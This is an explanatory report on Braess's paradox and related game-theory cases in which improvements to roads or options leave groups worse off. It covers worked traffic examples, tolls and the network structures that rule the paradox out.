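# Braess's Paradox and Other Cases Where Individual Improvements Leave the Group Worse Off

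## When an improvement makes a group worse off

Braess's paradox is the result that opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, even though the number of drivers stays the same and nobody has to use the road. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in 1968. In the usual textbook example, which *On Information Controls* (2026) repeats, adding a link that takes no time to cross between two existing routes raises each driver's travel time from 1.5 to 2 units. Similar things happen outside road networks. Fishermen who get better boats, or competing firms whose production becomes cheaper, can end up with less than they had before once everybody has adjusted.

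Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do, provides the tools for explaining such cases. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a rule that sets everyone's payoff for every combination of choices. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) supplied the central concept, now called a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, so long as players may pick at random among their options.

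In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players can therefore be in equilibrium even if both would gain by changing together. Nash built the theory for participants who act independently, without forming coalitions. An equilibrium is a prediction about where people stop adjusting, even though they may be quite unhappy with the result.

Traffic is easier to analyze as shares of a flow than as individual drivers. A Wardrop equilibrium (or user equilibrium) is a traffic pattern in which all used routes between two points take equal time and no unused route is faster. The British traffic researcher John Wardrop proposed this criterion in 1952. It applies the Nash equilibrium to a crowd so large that one driver's switch makes no visible difference to travel times. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) classes these models as congestion games, in which players choose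 sets of resources, such as the roads along a route, and each resource gets worse for its users as more players use it.

The social optimum is the pattern of choices with the lowest total cost or the highest total payoff for the group. It often differs from the equilibrium, and the oldest standard example has only two roads.

### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou described two roads that lead from the same start to the same destination. Carts spread over them until the trouble of driving is equal on both. Moving a few carts off the crowded road might then make driving much easier for those who stay, while hardly slowing the other road. Pigou concluded that a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would improve on the natural outcome. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian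 Congestion Tolls*, quotes the whole passage, which contains no numbers.

Later writers added the numbers. In the version that Roughgarden uses, if we measure travel time in hours, the wide road always takes one hour and the narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of the traffic on it. The narrow road takes a full hour only if everybody is on it, so it is never the slower choice. Everybody therefore takes it, and everybody drives for an hour.

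If half the drivers take the wide road, they still need an hour, but the other half need only thirty minutes, and the average falls to 45 minutes. This is the best possible split, because the average time in hours is *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1, or 1 − *x* + *x*², where *x* is the fraction on the narrow road, and this is smallest at *x* = 1/2. Compared with the equilibrium, this split is better for half the drivers and worse for none. But it does not last if drivers choose freely, because anyone on the wide road can save almost half an hour by switching to the narrow one.

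The obstacle is an externality, the effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff. A driver on the narrow road spends *x* hours there. He also slows everyone else on the road a little, and these delays add up to another *x* hours, which he has no reason to consider. When the whole town is on the narrow road, each driver adds two hours to the group's total travel time, only one of which is his own. At the optimum, the delay each driver on the narrow road causes others is half an hour, so a toll worth half an hour makes the two roads equally attractive and keeps the traffic evenly split.

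Pigou used the roads, as McDonald shows, to argue that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much even when they do no uncompensated harm to others. Textbooks often credit him with using the roads as an example of an externality, but he discussed that kind of harm elsewhere in the book. The American economist Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient toll anyway, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s to illustrate externalities, and it has been used that way since.

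The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the social optimum. For Pigou's roads it is 4/3, the ratio of the two averages, 60 minutes and 45 minutes. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed this ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* as a measure of what a system loses through lack of coordination. Their conference version, a decade earlier, called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001.

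The price of anarchy is defined using the worst equilibrium because a game can have several. Roughgarden describes four players on a triangle of roads whose total cost is 4 in one equilibrium and 10 in another. The optimum is also 4, so the price of anarchy is 5/2, even though the players could just as well have settled on the best pattern. In models with very many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, all the equilibria of a given network have the same cost, which makes it easier to compare a network before and after a change.

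### Improvements and reversals

In this report, an improvement is a change that would make nobody worse off if everyone's choices stayed the same. Adding an option, lowering a cost and raising a payoff all count. A reversal is an improvement that leads to an equilibrium that is worse for the group. "Worse for the group" can mean that every member loses or only that the total payoff falls, so each case needs a label.

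Two players are enough to produce a reversal. Suppose two neighbours share a well. Each can draw water sparingly (C) or draw as much as possible (D), which is hard work by hand and leaves less for the other. Then a pump comes on the market, and it adds 2 to a player's payoff whenever he uses D. The game is the same for both neighbours, so one table covers either of them:

| Own choice | Neighbour's choice | Own payoff without the pump | Own payoff with the pump |
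|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 3 | 3 |
| C | D | 1 | 1 |
| D | C | 2 | 4 |
| D | D | 0 | 2 |

Without pumps, C gives a player more than D whatever the neighbour does: 3 against 2 if he chooses C, and 1 against 0 if he chooses D. In game theory, C is said to dominate D. Both players therefore choose C and get 3 each. With pumps, D dominates C, giving 4 against 3 if the neighbour chooses C and 2 against 1 if he chooses D, so both players choose D and get 2 each. Both end up worse off even though the pumps lowered no payoff in the table.

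The first neighbour to switch goes from 3 to 4 and pushes the other from 3 to 1. The other then switches too, which raises him from 1 to 2 and drops the first from 4 to 2. Each switch leaves the mover 1 better off and his neighbour 2 worse off. *Paradoxes in Social Networks with Multiple Products* (2013) presents Braess's paradox in much the same way, as a new option that sets off a chain of individually sensible moves ending in an equilibrium that is worse for every player.

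The change in each player's payoff has three parts. The direct effect is what the improvement does with everyone's choices held fixed, which here is 0 because nobody was using D when the pumps arrived. Each player also gains 1 from his own switch. The strategic effect is what the change in the others' choices adds or takes away, and here it takes away 2. So 3 becomes 3 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 2. Everyone loses only when the strategic effect is negative and outweighs the direct effect and the gains from adapting combined.

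The outcome also depends on how good the pump is. Suppose it adds *b* instead of 2. If *b* is below 1, drawing heavily still isn't worthwhile and nothing changes. If *b* is between 1 and 3, both neighbours use the pump and each ends up with *b*, which is less than the 3 they had before. The loss is largest when *b* is just above 1, where the pump is barely worth using. If *b* is above 3, both use the pump and again end up with *b*, which is now a gain.

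Suppose instead that only one neighbour gets a pump that adds 2. He switches to D, the other stays with C, and they receive 4 and 1. The total falls from 6 to 5, but the owner of the pump is better off, so this is a reversal only in the weaker sense. Neither neighbour would refuse a pump, because it raises its owner's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other has none and from 1 to 2 if the other has one. Each would even pay for a pump, although both are worse off when both have pumps than when neither does.

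A private improvement can even hurt the person who receives it. *Solution Set 12*, a sheet of answers to exercises by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, contains a game in which player 1 has a dominant action and both players get 3. If only the payoffs from her other action rise, by enough to make that action dominant instead, she switches to it. Player 2's payoffs are the same as before, but his best reply to her new action is different, so he switches too. She ends up with 2 and he with 1. If she were forbidden to use the improved action, she would get 3 again.

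None of this can happen in a strictly competitive game, where any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. Each of player 2's actions limits how much player 1 can get, and if the game has an equilibrium, her payoff in it is the lowest of these limits. Raising her payoffs cannot lower any of the limits, so it cannot lower her equilibrium payoff. Both players can end up worse off only if there is some outcome that they both prefer to another.

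### Why it looks like a paradox

The pump example is surprising but not contradictory. The pump didn't lower the payoffs for any pair of choices, but both players got less because they chose differently once it was there. These facts seem to clash because most people apply to groups a rule that holds for one person deciding alone.

When someone who decides alone picks the best option from a list, adding options cannot make them worse off, because all the old ones are still there. *Solution Set 12* states that the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any part of it. Raising the value of some options cannot hurt them either. This assumes that they can ignore a new option without difficulty, which may not hold when self-control is a problem. Someone on a diet, for example, may have good reason to prefer a house without biscuits.

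The same is true of a planner who controls everyone's choices. She chooses among whole patterns of choices instead of single actions, and every old pattern is still available. For example, she can leave both pumps in the shed. In Braess's network, as Roughgarden notes, the best traffic pattern after the new link opens is the one drivers had reached by themselves before it opened, so a planner would send nobody across the link and lose nothing.

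The neighbours at the well have no such power, because each can ignore his own pump but not the other's. *Paradoxical examples of social networks games with product choice* (2016) uses the name "paradox of choice" for cases like this, where new strategies lead to an equilibrium in which every player's payoff is lower. Its examples come from games in which people gain by choosing the same product as others. This is the opposite of congestion, so crowding cannot be essential to the paradox.

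### Inefficiency without reversal

An equilibrium is inefficient if it falls short of the social optimum of the same game, whereas a reversal compares the equilibria of two games, one before an improvement and one after it. The literature often fails to distinguish the two ideas. For instance, *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) likens Braess's paradox to the Prisoner's Dilemma and to price competition between two firms because the equilibrium is inefficient in all three. This is correct, but it omits the distinctive feature of Braess's paradox, that added capacity made the equilibrium worse.

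The equilibrium on Pigou's roads wastes a quarter of the driving time, yet improving either road never lengthens anyone's journey. If the wide road is sped up to 40 minutes, a third of the drivers move to it, and both roads then take 40 minutes. If the narrow road is sped up, everyone stays on it and arrives sooner. Roughgarden replaces the travel time *x* on the narrow road with *x* raised to a high power, so that the road has almost no delay until nearly everyone is on it. The price of anarchy then grows without limit as the power rises, but improving either road still does no harm.

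If an improvement makes a group worse off in total, the new equilibrium must be inefficient. The old choices are still available after the improvement, with payoffs at least as high as before, so the new social optimum is at least as good as the old equilibrium. A new equilibrium that is worse in total than the old one therefore falls short of the new optimum. The old equilibrium may have been efficient. The two neighbours were at their optimum, with a total of 6, before they got a pump. Afterwards the optimum is still 6, but the equilibrium gives 4. In games about costs, the same argument shows that an improvement can multiply the group's total equilibrium cost by at most the price of anarchy of the improved game.

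With the pumps installed, the neighbours are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou call the best-known example of an equilibrium that misses the overall optimum. Taken alone, the table with the pumps shows only an inefficient outcome. It takes a comparison with the earlier table to show a reversal, in which the improvement left the group worse off. Removing the improvement helps after a reversal, but may achieve nothing if the outcome is merely inefficient. *Paradoxes in Social Networks with Multiple Products* also states Braess's paradox in terms of removal, with the closing of a road shortening everyone's trip. In Pigou's example, by contrast, everybody still drives for an hour if either road is closed.

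## Braess's road network

Dietrich Braess was 29 and had just moved from theoretical physics to mathematics when Walter Knödel, a professor from Stuttgart, gave a seminar in Münster in 1967. In his lecture slides, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess recalls that he wanted to study Knödel's traffic algorithm and that a counterintuitive example was a good way to show the differences between the ideas involved. He did not know Wardrop's 1952 paper or the 1956 book in which Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten expressed Wardrop's principles mathematically, and on the slides he calls this lucky.

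Braess (1968), in *Über ein Paradoxon aus der Verkehrsplanung*, had to define both the equilibrium and the optimum for himself. He called a Wardrop equilibrium a "critical flow". He wrote that his approach differed considerably from a game-theoretic one, although he now calls the result a Nash equilibrium in his slides. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, find it remarkable that he worked so rigorously with no knowledge of the field.

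The paper was in German, and English-speaking researchers learned of it mainly from a short note that J. D. Murchland published in 1970. Murchland also reported a case from Stuttgart that seemed to fit the paradox. A full translation came only in 2005. According to *The Braess Paradox*, a web page by the Virtual Center for Supernetworks at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Braess asked the network researcher Anna Nagurney for help with it, and her doctoral student Tina Wakolbinger joined them. By then, 95 papers in the Web of Science database had cited the German original.

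### The example with six cars

*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) gives the example as Braess first wrote it. Every car travels from the same starting point to the same destination, through a north junction or a south junction. The travel time on each road depends on *f*, the number of cars using it per unit of time. Braess named no unit for the travel times, so this section uses minutes. The labels "narrow" and "wide" only help tell the roads apart.

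| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Start to north junction (narrow) | 10*f* |
| North junction to destination (wide) | 50 + *f* |
| Start to south junction (wide) | 50 + *f* |
| South junction to destination (narrow) | 10*f* |
| North junction to south junction (new) | 10 + *f* |

A narrow road is very fast when empty, but each car adds ten minutes for everyone on it. A wide road is slow even when empty, but extra cars barely slow it further. Before the new road opens, there are two routes, north and south, each with one narrow and one wide road. With six cars, three take each route. The narrow road takes 30 minutes and the wide road 53, so every trip takes 83 minutes.

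The new road creates a third route, the shortcut, which uses both narrow roads and avoids both wide ones. When it opens, the narrow roads still take 30 minutes each and the empty new road takes 10. A single driver, who adds almost nothing to the traffic, can therefore make the trip in 70 minutes instead of 83. Braess's slides list this 13-minute saving, followed by the words "Later, however!", because the saving does not last.

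Drivers keep switching to the shortcut until it is no faster than the other routes, which happens when two cars use each of the three routes. Each narrow road then carries four cars and takes 40 minutes, each wide road takes 52 and the new road takes 12. The north and south routes each take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes and the shortcut takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92, so every driver's trip is nine minutes longer than it was before the new road opened.

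Suppose six drivers, three on each route, each need 83 minutes, and one driver on the north route tries the shortcut. His trip now takes 81 minutes, including the delay his own car adds. The two drivers still on the north route each save a minute because their wide road has one car fewer. But he also adds a car to the narrow road at the end of the south route, so the three drivers there now need 93 minutes. One of them switches to the shortcut to cut her time to 92, which adds a car to the narrow road at the start of the north route. All six drivers now need 92 minutes.

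The first driver saved two minutes but added a net 28 minutes to the other five drivers' total travel time. The second saved one minute but added a net 29 to the others' total. Going back doesn't help either of them, because anyone who now changes route alone needs at least 93 minutes. If all six agreed to stay off the new road, their trips would take 83 minutes again, but each of them could then save time by breaking the agreement.

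### What happens at other levels of traffic

The choice of six matters because the new road does no harm when traffic is much lighter or much heavier. Let *d* be the demand, the number of cars that make the trip per unit of time. Without the new road, half the cars take each route, and the trip lasts 10 · *d*/2 + 50 + *d*/2, or 50 + 5.5*d*.

Suppose *x* cars take the north route, *x* take the south route and *y* take the shortcut once the new road is added, so that 2*x* + *y* = *d*. Each narrow road then carries *x* + *y* cars. The north and south routes take 50 + 11*x* + 10*y* minutes, and the shortcut takes 10 + 20*x* + 21*y*.

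In light traffic everybody uses the shortcut, which takes 10 + 21*d* minutes. A driver who switched to the north route would need 50 + 10*d*, which is no faster as long as *d* is at most 40/11, or about 3.64. Above that, drivers use all three routes, and the travel times must be equal. This puts *x* = (11*d* − 40)/13 cars on each of the two original routes and *y* = (80 − 9*d*)/13 on the shortcut, and the trip takes (1010 + 31*d*)/13 minutes. At *d* = 6 this gives the two cars per route and the 92 minutes found above. The number of cars on the shortcut falls as *d* rises and reaches zero at *d* = 80/9, or about 8.89. In heavier traffic nobody uses the new road, and the time is 50 + 5.5*d* again.

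| Demand | Minutes without the new road | Minutes with it | Routes in use with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 | Shortcut only |
| 2.58 | 64.2 | 64.2 | Shortcut only |
| 3.64 | 70 | 86.4 | Shortcut only |
| 6 | 83 | 92 | All three |
| 8.89 | 98.9 | 98.9 | North and south |
| 20 | 160 | 160 | North and south |

The new road shortens trips when demand is below 80/31, or about 2.58, where 10 + 21*d* equals 50 + 5.5*d*. It lengthens them when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89, and makes no difference above that. The increase is greatest at a demand of about 3.64, where the new road adds over 16 minutes, so Braess's own example, with a demand of six, is fairly mild.

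Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, proved that in networks of this shape the paradox occurs only within such an intermediate range of demand. Zverovich and Avineri, in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, restate this result as a formula. If the narrow roads take *mf*, the wide roads *p* + *nf* and the new road *q* + *nf*, with *p* larger than *q* and *m* larger than *n*, the paradox occurs exactly when *d* lies between 2(*p* − *q*)/(3*m* + *n*) and 2(*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *n*). Braess's numbers give 80/31 and 80/9. The upper limit grows without bound as the wide roads become almost as sensitive to traffic as the narrow ones.

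Zverovich and Avineri dropped the assumption that the two roads in each pair, narrow and wide, are alike. In their numerical example, the paradox still occurred only within a limited range of demand. They also showed that the four-junction network can represent a larger one, with each road standing for a chain of roads, some of which carry a fixed amount of traffic from elsewhere. This works because the linear travel times along a chain add up to a single linear travel time.

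On the four-junction network, the paradox requires a new road that is attractive when traffic is light and leads drivers onto roads that clog easily. Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, state the test for any linear travel times. For the paradox to occur at some demand, the two roads that the shortcut shares with the old routes must be more sensitive to traffic than the two it avoids, meaning that the product of their slopes is larger. In Braess's example the products are 100 and 1. Two further inequalities concern the time that the shortcut saves on empty roads. In Braess's example it saves 40 minutes over the wide road from the north junction to the destination, and 40 minutes over the wide road from the start to the south junction. The inequalities always hold if both savings are positive and never hold if neither is. If only one is positive, they depend on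 the slopes.

The paradox also disappears in heavy traffic on other networks. In *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010), Nagurney proved that if a new route makes every driver's trip longer at some demand, there is a higher demand at which nobody uses that route. The proof allows networks of any shape, but it assumes that the time on each road is a linear function of traffic, and that drivers use every route at the original demand and continue to do so as demand rises, until the new route empties. For Braess's network, her formula gives an increase of 2 8/9 over the original six, which is the 8.89 in the table. The new route empties because extra cars slow both narrow roads, and the shortcut uses both, whereas each old route uses only one.

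Nagurney's description of drivers abandoning the shortcut as a "wisdom of crowds" seems generous. At a demand of 8.89, they need almost 99 minutes, seven more than when the paradox added nine minutes to each trip. They leave the shortcut because it has become too slow, and their trip would take just as long if it had never been built.

Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, showed that in networks with one start, one destination and linear travel times, a route that causes the paradox at one demand must shorten trips at some lower demand. In Braess's network, the route over the shortcut does so when demand is below 2.58. Removing a road is therefore a harder decision than the case of six cars suggests, since a road that slows drivers at rush hour may help them at night. They also found a way to detect the paradox without comparing networks.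 Equilibrium travel time rises with demand in straight segments, and if the slope ever increases from one segment to the next, some set of routes causes the paradox at some demand. In Braess's network, the slope is 21 in light traffic, falls to about 2.4 while drivers use all three routes, and rises to 5.5 once no one uses the shortcut.

All these results assume a fixed number of trips. People may travel less when trips take longer, and Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, added this to Braess's original network. In his main case, the first traveller will accept a trip of up to 180 minutes, and this limit falls by 30 minutes with each further unit of traffic. The new road then raises the travel time from 70.14 to 80 minutes and lowers demand from 3.66 to 3.33 units. Levinson tried 143 combinations of the starting limit and the rate at which it falls. The road lengthened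 the trip in 97 of them, and traffic fell in all 97. In the other 46, traffic grew, as planners usually expect when they add capacity. A drop in traffic after a road opens would therefore not prove that people had stopped wanting to travel.

### The equilibrium as a minimum

Each driver in Braess's network minimises only their own travel time, but the equilibrium flows minimise a single quantity for the whole network. Braess proved this in the same paper, twelve years after Beckmann and his co-authors had found it.

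The quantity is the sum, over all roads, of the area under each road's travel-time curve *t*(*f*) from zero to its actual flow. If cars joined a road little by little, this area would be the total of the travel times they met on arrival. A narrow road that carries *f* cars contributes 5*f*², a wide road 50*f* + *f*²/2 and the new road 10*f* + *f*²/2. The equilibrium is the pattern of flows that minimises the sum while bringing every car to its destination. Since travel times never fall as traffic grows, this minimisation is a convex program, which means that any local minimum is also the overall minimum.

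Moving a tiny amount of traffic from one route to another changes the sum of areas by that amount times the difference between the two routes' travel times. If any used route were slower than another, moving traffic to the faster route would lower the sum. At the minimum, no move can lower the sum, so the flows are a Wardrop equilibrium. Braess also concluded from the program that an equilibrium exists whenever the travel times are continuous and never fall with traffic, and that it is unique if every route includes at least one road that gets slower with every extra car.

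The sum of areas is easy to mistake for total travel time, which would be 10*f*² for a narrow road, 50*f* + *f*² for a wide one and 10*f* + *f*² for the new one. The two differ because the cars that arrive early also wait longer once others join them, and the sum of areas leaves this out. With six cars, *y* of them on the shortcut and the rest split evenly between north and south, the two quantities are:

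- sum of areas: 399 − 13*y* + 3.25*y*²
- total travel time: 498 + 14*y* + 6.5*y*²

The sum of areas is smallest at *y* = 2, where it is 386. Total travel time is smallest at *y* = 0 and rises to 552 at *y* = 2. As traffic first moves onto the shortcut, the sum of areas falls at a rate of 13 (83 minus 70), while total travel time rises at a rate of 14.

Adding a road can never raise the minimum of the sum of areas, because every old traffic pattern is still possible. The rule that extra options do not harm someone who decides alone therefore holds in Braess's network, but only for this minimum, which no driver experiences.

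Braess also saw that the method relies on each driver delaying the others as much as they delay him. A truck slows a car more than a car slows a truck, so with mixed traffic there is in general no single quantity for the equilibrium to minimise. Later researchers treated such cases as variational inequalities, a more general type of problem that does not require the delays to be symmetric (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020, *The Braess Paradox*).

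The program is also useful in practice because a simpler way of computing the equilibrium fails. The simpler method divides the traffic into many small portions, sends each along whatever route is fastest at that moment, and never moves it again. Braess tried this on his network with a demand of 20. The first portions take the shortcut, since it is fastest on empty roads, and they stay there although nobody uses it at the true equilibrium. Even as the portions shrink toward zero, about 3.6 of the 20 units end up on a route that takes 250 minutes, while the others need about 176. At the true equilibrium, everyone would need 160. Nagurney and Boyce identify the procedure as incremental assignment, which was common in North American and British traffic forecasting.

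### Tolls that restore the optimum

As on Pigou's narrow road, the right toll equals the delay that a driver causes others. Nagurney and Nagurney calculate it for each of Braess's roads with a formula that Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow published in 1971. When travel times are linear, the toll is the socially optimal flow on the road multiplied by the slope of the road's travel time. At the optimum for six cars, three cars use each old road and none use the new one, so the toll is 30 on each narrow road, 3 on each wide road and 0 on the new road.

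On the north or south route, a driver now spends 83 minutes and pays 33 in tolls, for a total of 116 if a minute is worth one unit of money. The shortcut takes only 70 minutes but costs 60 in tolls, for a total of 130. Nobody takes it, and the old pattern is an equilibrium again. The new road itself is free, but drivers avoid it because of the tolls on the two narrow roads they would have to use to reach and leave it.

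The drivers save nine minutes, but with the tolls included their trip comes to 116 instead of 92, so they gain only if the authority returns the money in a way that does not depend on their route. For this particular demand, a toll of 13 on the new road alone is a cheaper solution. It raises the shortcut from 70 to 83, so nobody has a reason to use it and nobody pays anything, which is hardly different from closing the road.

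Closing the new road is not always best. Pas and Principio found that under tolls of the Dafermos and Sparrow kind, a new road lowers total travel time in some cases and makes no difference in others. In Braess's network, a planner minimizing total travel time would leave the new road empty when demand is above 40/9, or about 4.44. When demand is between 2.58 and 4.44, the road increases total travel time unless there are tolls, which make it reduce the total instead.

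With a demand of 3 and no new road, everyone needs 66.5 minutes, for a total of 199.5. With the road and no tolls, everyone takes the shortcut and needs 73 minutes, for a total of 219. With tolls, one unit of traffic takes each route, and the total falls to 193. The third of drivers on the shortcut then need 51 minutes, but the two thirds on the north and south routes need 71, which is longer than without the road.

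Braess objected to this kind of trade-off in a 1968 footnote, asking whether one can expect someone to put up with a long drive to lower the average. He therefore defined the optimum as the traffic pattern that minimizes the travel time on the slowest route in use. With six cars, both definitions give the same pattern. With a demand of 3, Braess's definition leaves the new road empty, and everyone needs 66.5 minutes.

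## Which networks exclude the paradox

Braess's network produces the paradox only for some levels of demand and some slopes of the travel times, and planners seldom know either for long. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who builds a network from scratch has to guess its future traffic, and that roadworks keep changing the costs in an existing one. It is therefore useful to know which networks are immune, meaning that no choice of cost functions and demands can produce the paradox. Immunity depends only on the network's layout, at least if there are very many users with the same cost functions and the cost of using a resource never falls as more people use it.

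### One origin and one destination

A network is series-parallel if one can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end (in series) or side by side between the same two endpoints (in parallel). Pigou's network is two roads joined in parallel. Braess's network without the new road is also series-parallel, since each route is two roads joined in series and the two routes are joined in parallel. With the new road, the network is not series-parallel.

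Igal Milchtaich's *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006) proves that a network with one origin, one destination and two-way roads is immune to Braess's paradox if and only if it is series-parallel. The paper also gives a simpler test, that no two routes may use the same road in opposite directions. Braess's network fails this test because one route uses the new road from the north junction to the south junction, and another could use it from south to north.

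The theorem covers improvements to existing roads as well as the addition of new ones. In Milchtaich's example, a fast road takes 1 + 6*x* minutes and a slow road takes 15 + 2*x*, where *x* is the share of the traffic on that road. Each of the two original routes has one road of each kind. If the bridge between them is a slow road, nobody uses it and every trip takes 20 minutes. If engineers upgrade it to a fast road, everybody drives over the three fast roads and every trip takes 21 minutes.

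To see why the paradox cannot occur in a series-parallel network, suppose that engineers improve some of the roads, the number of drivers stays the same, and the traffic settles again. Some route then consists entirely of roads that carried traffic before the improvement and carry no more of it now. This is obvious for a single road. If two networks are in series, all the drivers pass through both, so such a route through the first connects to such a route through the second. If they are in parallel, at least one of them had traffic before and has no more now, because the total has not grown, and that network contains such a route. Every series-parallel network is built from single roads by these two kinds of connection, so every one has such a route.

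Every road on this route is at least as fast as it was before the improvement, since its traffic has not grown and its cost function has not risen. In a series-parallel network, a route made up entirely of used roads takes exactly the equilibrium time, so this route took the old equilibrium time before the improvement and takes no longer now. Since no driver will choose a slower route when a faster one is available, the new equilibrium time is no higher than the old one.

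Braess's network has no route made up only of roads that lose traffic when the new road opens. With six cars, only the two wide roads lose traffic, and each of the three routes includes a narrow road. The wide roads do not connect, so a driver going from one to the other would have to cross the new road backwards, from the south junction to the north junction.

For the other half of the theorem, Milchtaich showed that every network that is not series-parallel contains a copy of Braess's, in the sense that it can be built from Braess's by splitting roads in two, adding roads between existing junctions, and lengthening the network at either end. The paradox appears in the larger network if the roads from Braess's network keep their travel times, the extra stretches take no time, and the added roads are too slow for anyone to use. Electrical engineers call the shape of Braess's network a Wheatstone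 bridge.

The shape is hard to avoid. Two adjacent city blocks contain it when drivers cross from one corner to the opposite one, with the street between the blocks as the bridge. But immunity is a strict standard, because it has to hold for every possible set of travel times. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, studied one-way grids in which the travel time on every street is the same linear function of its traffic. They found that no single added road can cause the paradox in a square grid smaller than seven blocks by seven. They also proved that a new road straight from the origin to the destination never does harm in any network. It takes drivers off the old roads, and with a single origin and destination, equilibrium travel time never rises when traffic falls.

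A series-parallel network can still have a bad equilibrium. Milchtaich describes a seaside town with two beaches, where every visitor picks one for Saturday and one for Sunday. A visitor loses 2*x* units of pleasure by going to the North Beach, where *x* is the share of visitors who go there, and 2 + *x* by going to the more distant South Beach, where *x* is the share who go to that beach. In equilibrium, everybody goes north on both days and loses 4 units. If half of them went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each would lose only 3½. This equilibrium is worse than the one on Pigou's roads, where the better split helped only half the drivers. Yet no improvement to either beach can hurt the visitors, and no entry fee that depends on crowding can make them all better off.

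Milchtaich found that only a smaller class of networks guarantees that no rearrangement of the traffic would benefit everyone. In these networks, every route has at least one road that belongs to no other route. When users differ, for example because some mind delays on a certain road more than others do, a series-parallel layout is no longer enough to exclude the paradox, and only this smaller class excludes it.

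One-way streets do not leave less room for the paradox, even though nobody can cross the bridge backwards. Chen, Diao and Hu (2016) proved in *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox* that if every road lies on some route from the origin to the destination, a network of one-way streets is immune exactly when its layout, ignoring the arrows, is series-parallel.

### Several origins and destinations

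Real traffic has many origins and destinations, and in that case even a triangle of roads can produce the paradox. In an example by Fujishige and colleagues, half the traffic drives to a city from a town and half from a village. The road from the town to the city always takes 1 unit of time. The road from the village to the city takes *x*, the share of all traffic that uses it, and the road from the town to the village takes 3. Everybody drives straight to the city, so the town's drivers need 1 unit and the village's drivers need ½.

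Suppose an improvement cuts the time between town and village from 3 to 0. The town's drivers now go through the village, because that route is faster until all of them take it. The village road then carries all the traffic and takes 1 unit. The town's drivers gain nothing, and the villagers' trip takes twice as long although their route is the same. Total travel time rises from ¾ to 1.

The roads each group can use form a series-parallel network, so the paradox comes from how the two networks overlap. Chen and colleagues found the exact condition that excludes the paradox, which they define as any case in which closing roads would help at least one group and hurt none. Each group's network must be series-parallel, and any two networks must either share no roads or share only whole blocks. A block is a part of a network that stays connected when any one junction is removed and that isn't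 contained in a larger such part. The two groups must also enter and leave a shared block at the same two junctions, though they may cross it in opposite directions if its roads are two-way.

The triangle violates this condition because it is a single block for the town's drivers, and the villagers share only one of its three roads. If several series-parallel districts lie in a row, each joined to the next at one junction, no improvement hurts anyone, even when some groups drive through all the districts and others through only one or two.

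With several groups of drivers, a fall in traffic can increase total travel time. Fujishige and colleagues give an example with three groups, the third of which has *M* drivers on a road that takes no time as long as it carries at most *M*. Two units of traffic in the second group then stop driving, perhaps because a railway has opened. The first group moves onto the road they used and continues onto the third group's road, overloading it. Total travel time goes from 6 to *M* + 2, so it doubles if *M* is 10.

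### Choices that are not routes

Users may choose things other than routes. A company may need space in several data centres, or a telecommunications firm may need a set of cables that connects all its offices. Fujishige and colleagues asked which families of choices are immune to the paradox when a strategy can be any set of resources. They distinguished two forms of it. In the strong Braess paradox, an improvement raises the equilibrium cost for at least one group of users. In the weak form, it raises the equilibrium cost of at least one resource. They count a fall in demand as an improvement.

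A strong paradox always involves a weak one, since a group can end up worse off only if some resource has become worse to use. But a weak paradox can occur without a strong one. Suppose one unit of traffic can take road *a* and then *b*, or road *c* and then *d*. Roads *a* and *c* take as much time as they have traffic, *b* takes 1 and *d* takes 0. Everyone uses *c* and *d*, and the trip takes 1. If the time on *b* falls to 0, the traffic splits evenly and the trip takes ½. The time on *a* rises from 0 to ½, so the paradox is weak but not strong.

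Nobody minds this, because everyone who uses *a* chose to. The weak form starts to matter when some people have no choice. If every resource has a group that can use only that resource, the two forms coincide, because any increase in a resource's cost then affects someone who cannot switch.

Fujishige and colleagues found that the weak paradox is impossible exactly when each group's choices form a matroid, a structure from combinatorics that captures the idea of free substitution. Suppose every user must store a file on any two of four servers. Compare any two permitted choices, say servers 1 and 2 and servers 3 and 4. Whichever server a user drops from the first pair, she can replace it with one from the second pair and still have a permitted choice. A family of choices with this swapping property, in which no choice contains another, is the set of bases of a matroid. (If some choices do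 contain others, only the smallest ones need to pass.)

The sets of cables that connect all of a firm's offices without forming a loop also pass the test. Removing a cable from such a set splits the offices into two groups, and any other such set must include a cable that reconnects them. Routes usually fail the test. In Braess's network, a driver who replaces one road of the north route with one road of the south route can no longer reach the destination.

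Suppose each user keeps copies on two of four servers, and each server's delay equals the share of users on it. In equilibrium, half the users are on each server, so every delay is 0.5. Engineers then halve the delay of server 4 at any given load. In the new equilibrium, 80 percent of users keep a copy on server 4 and 40 percent keep one on each of the others. All four delays fall to 0.4, including those of the three servers that were not improved.

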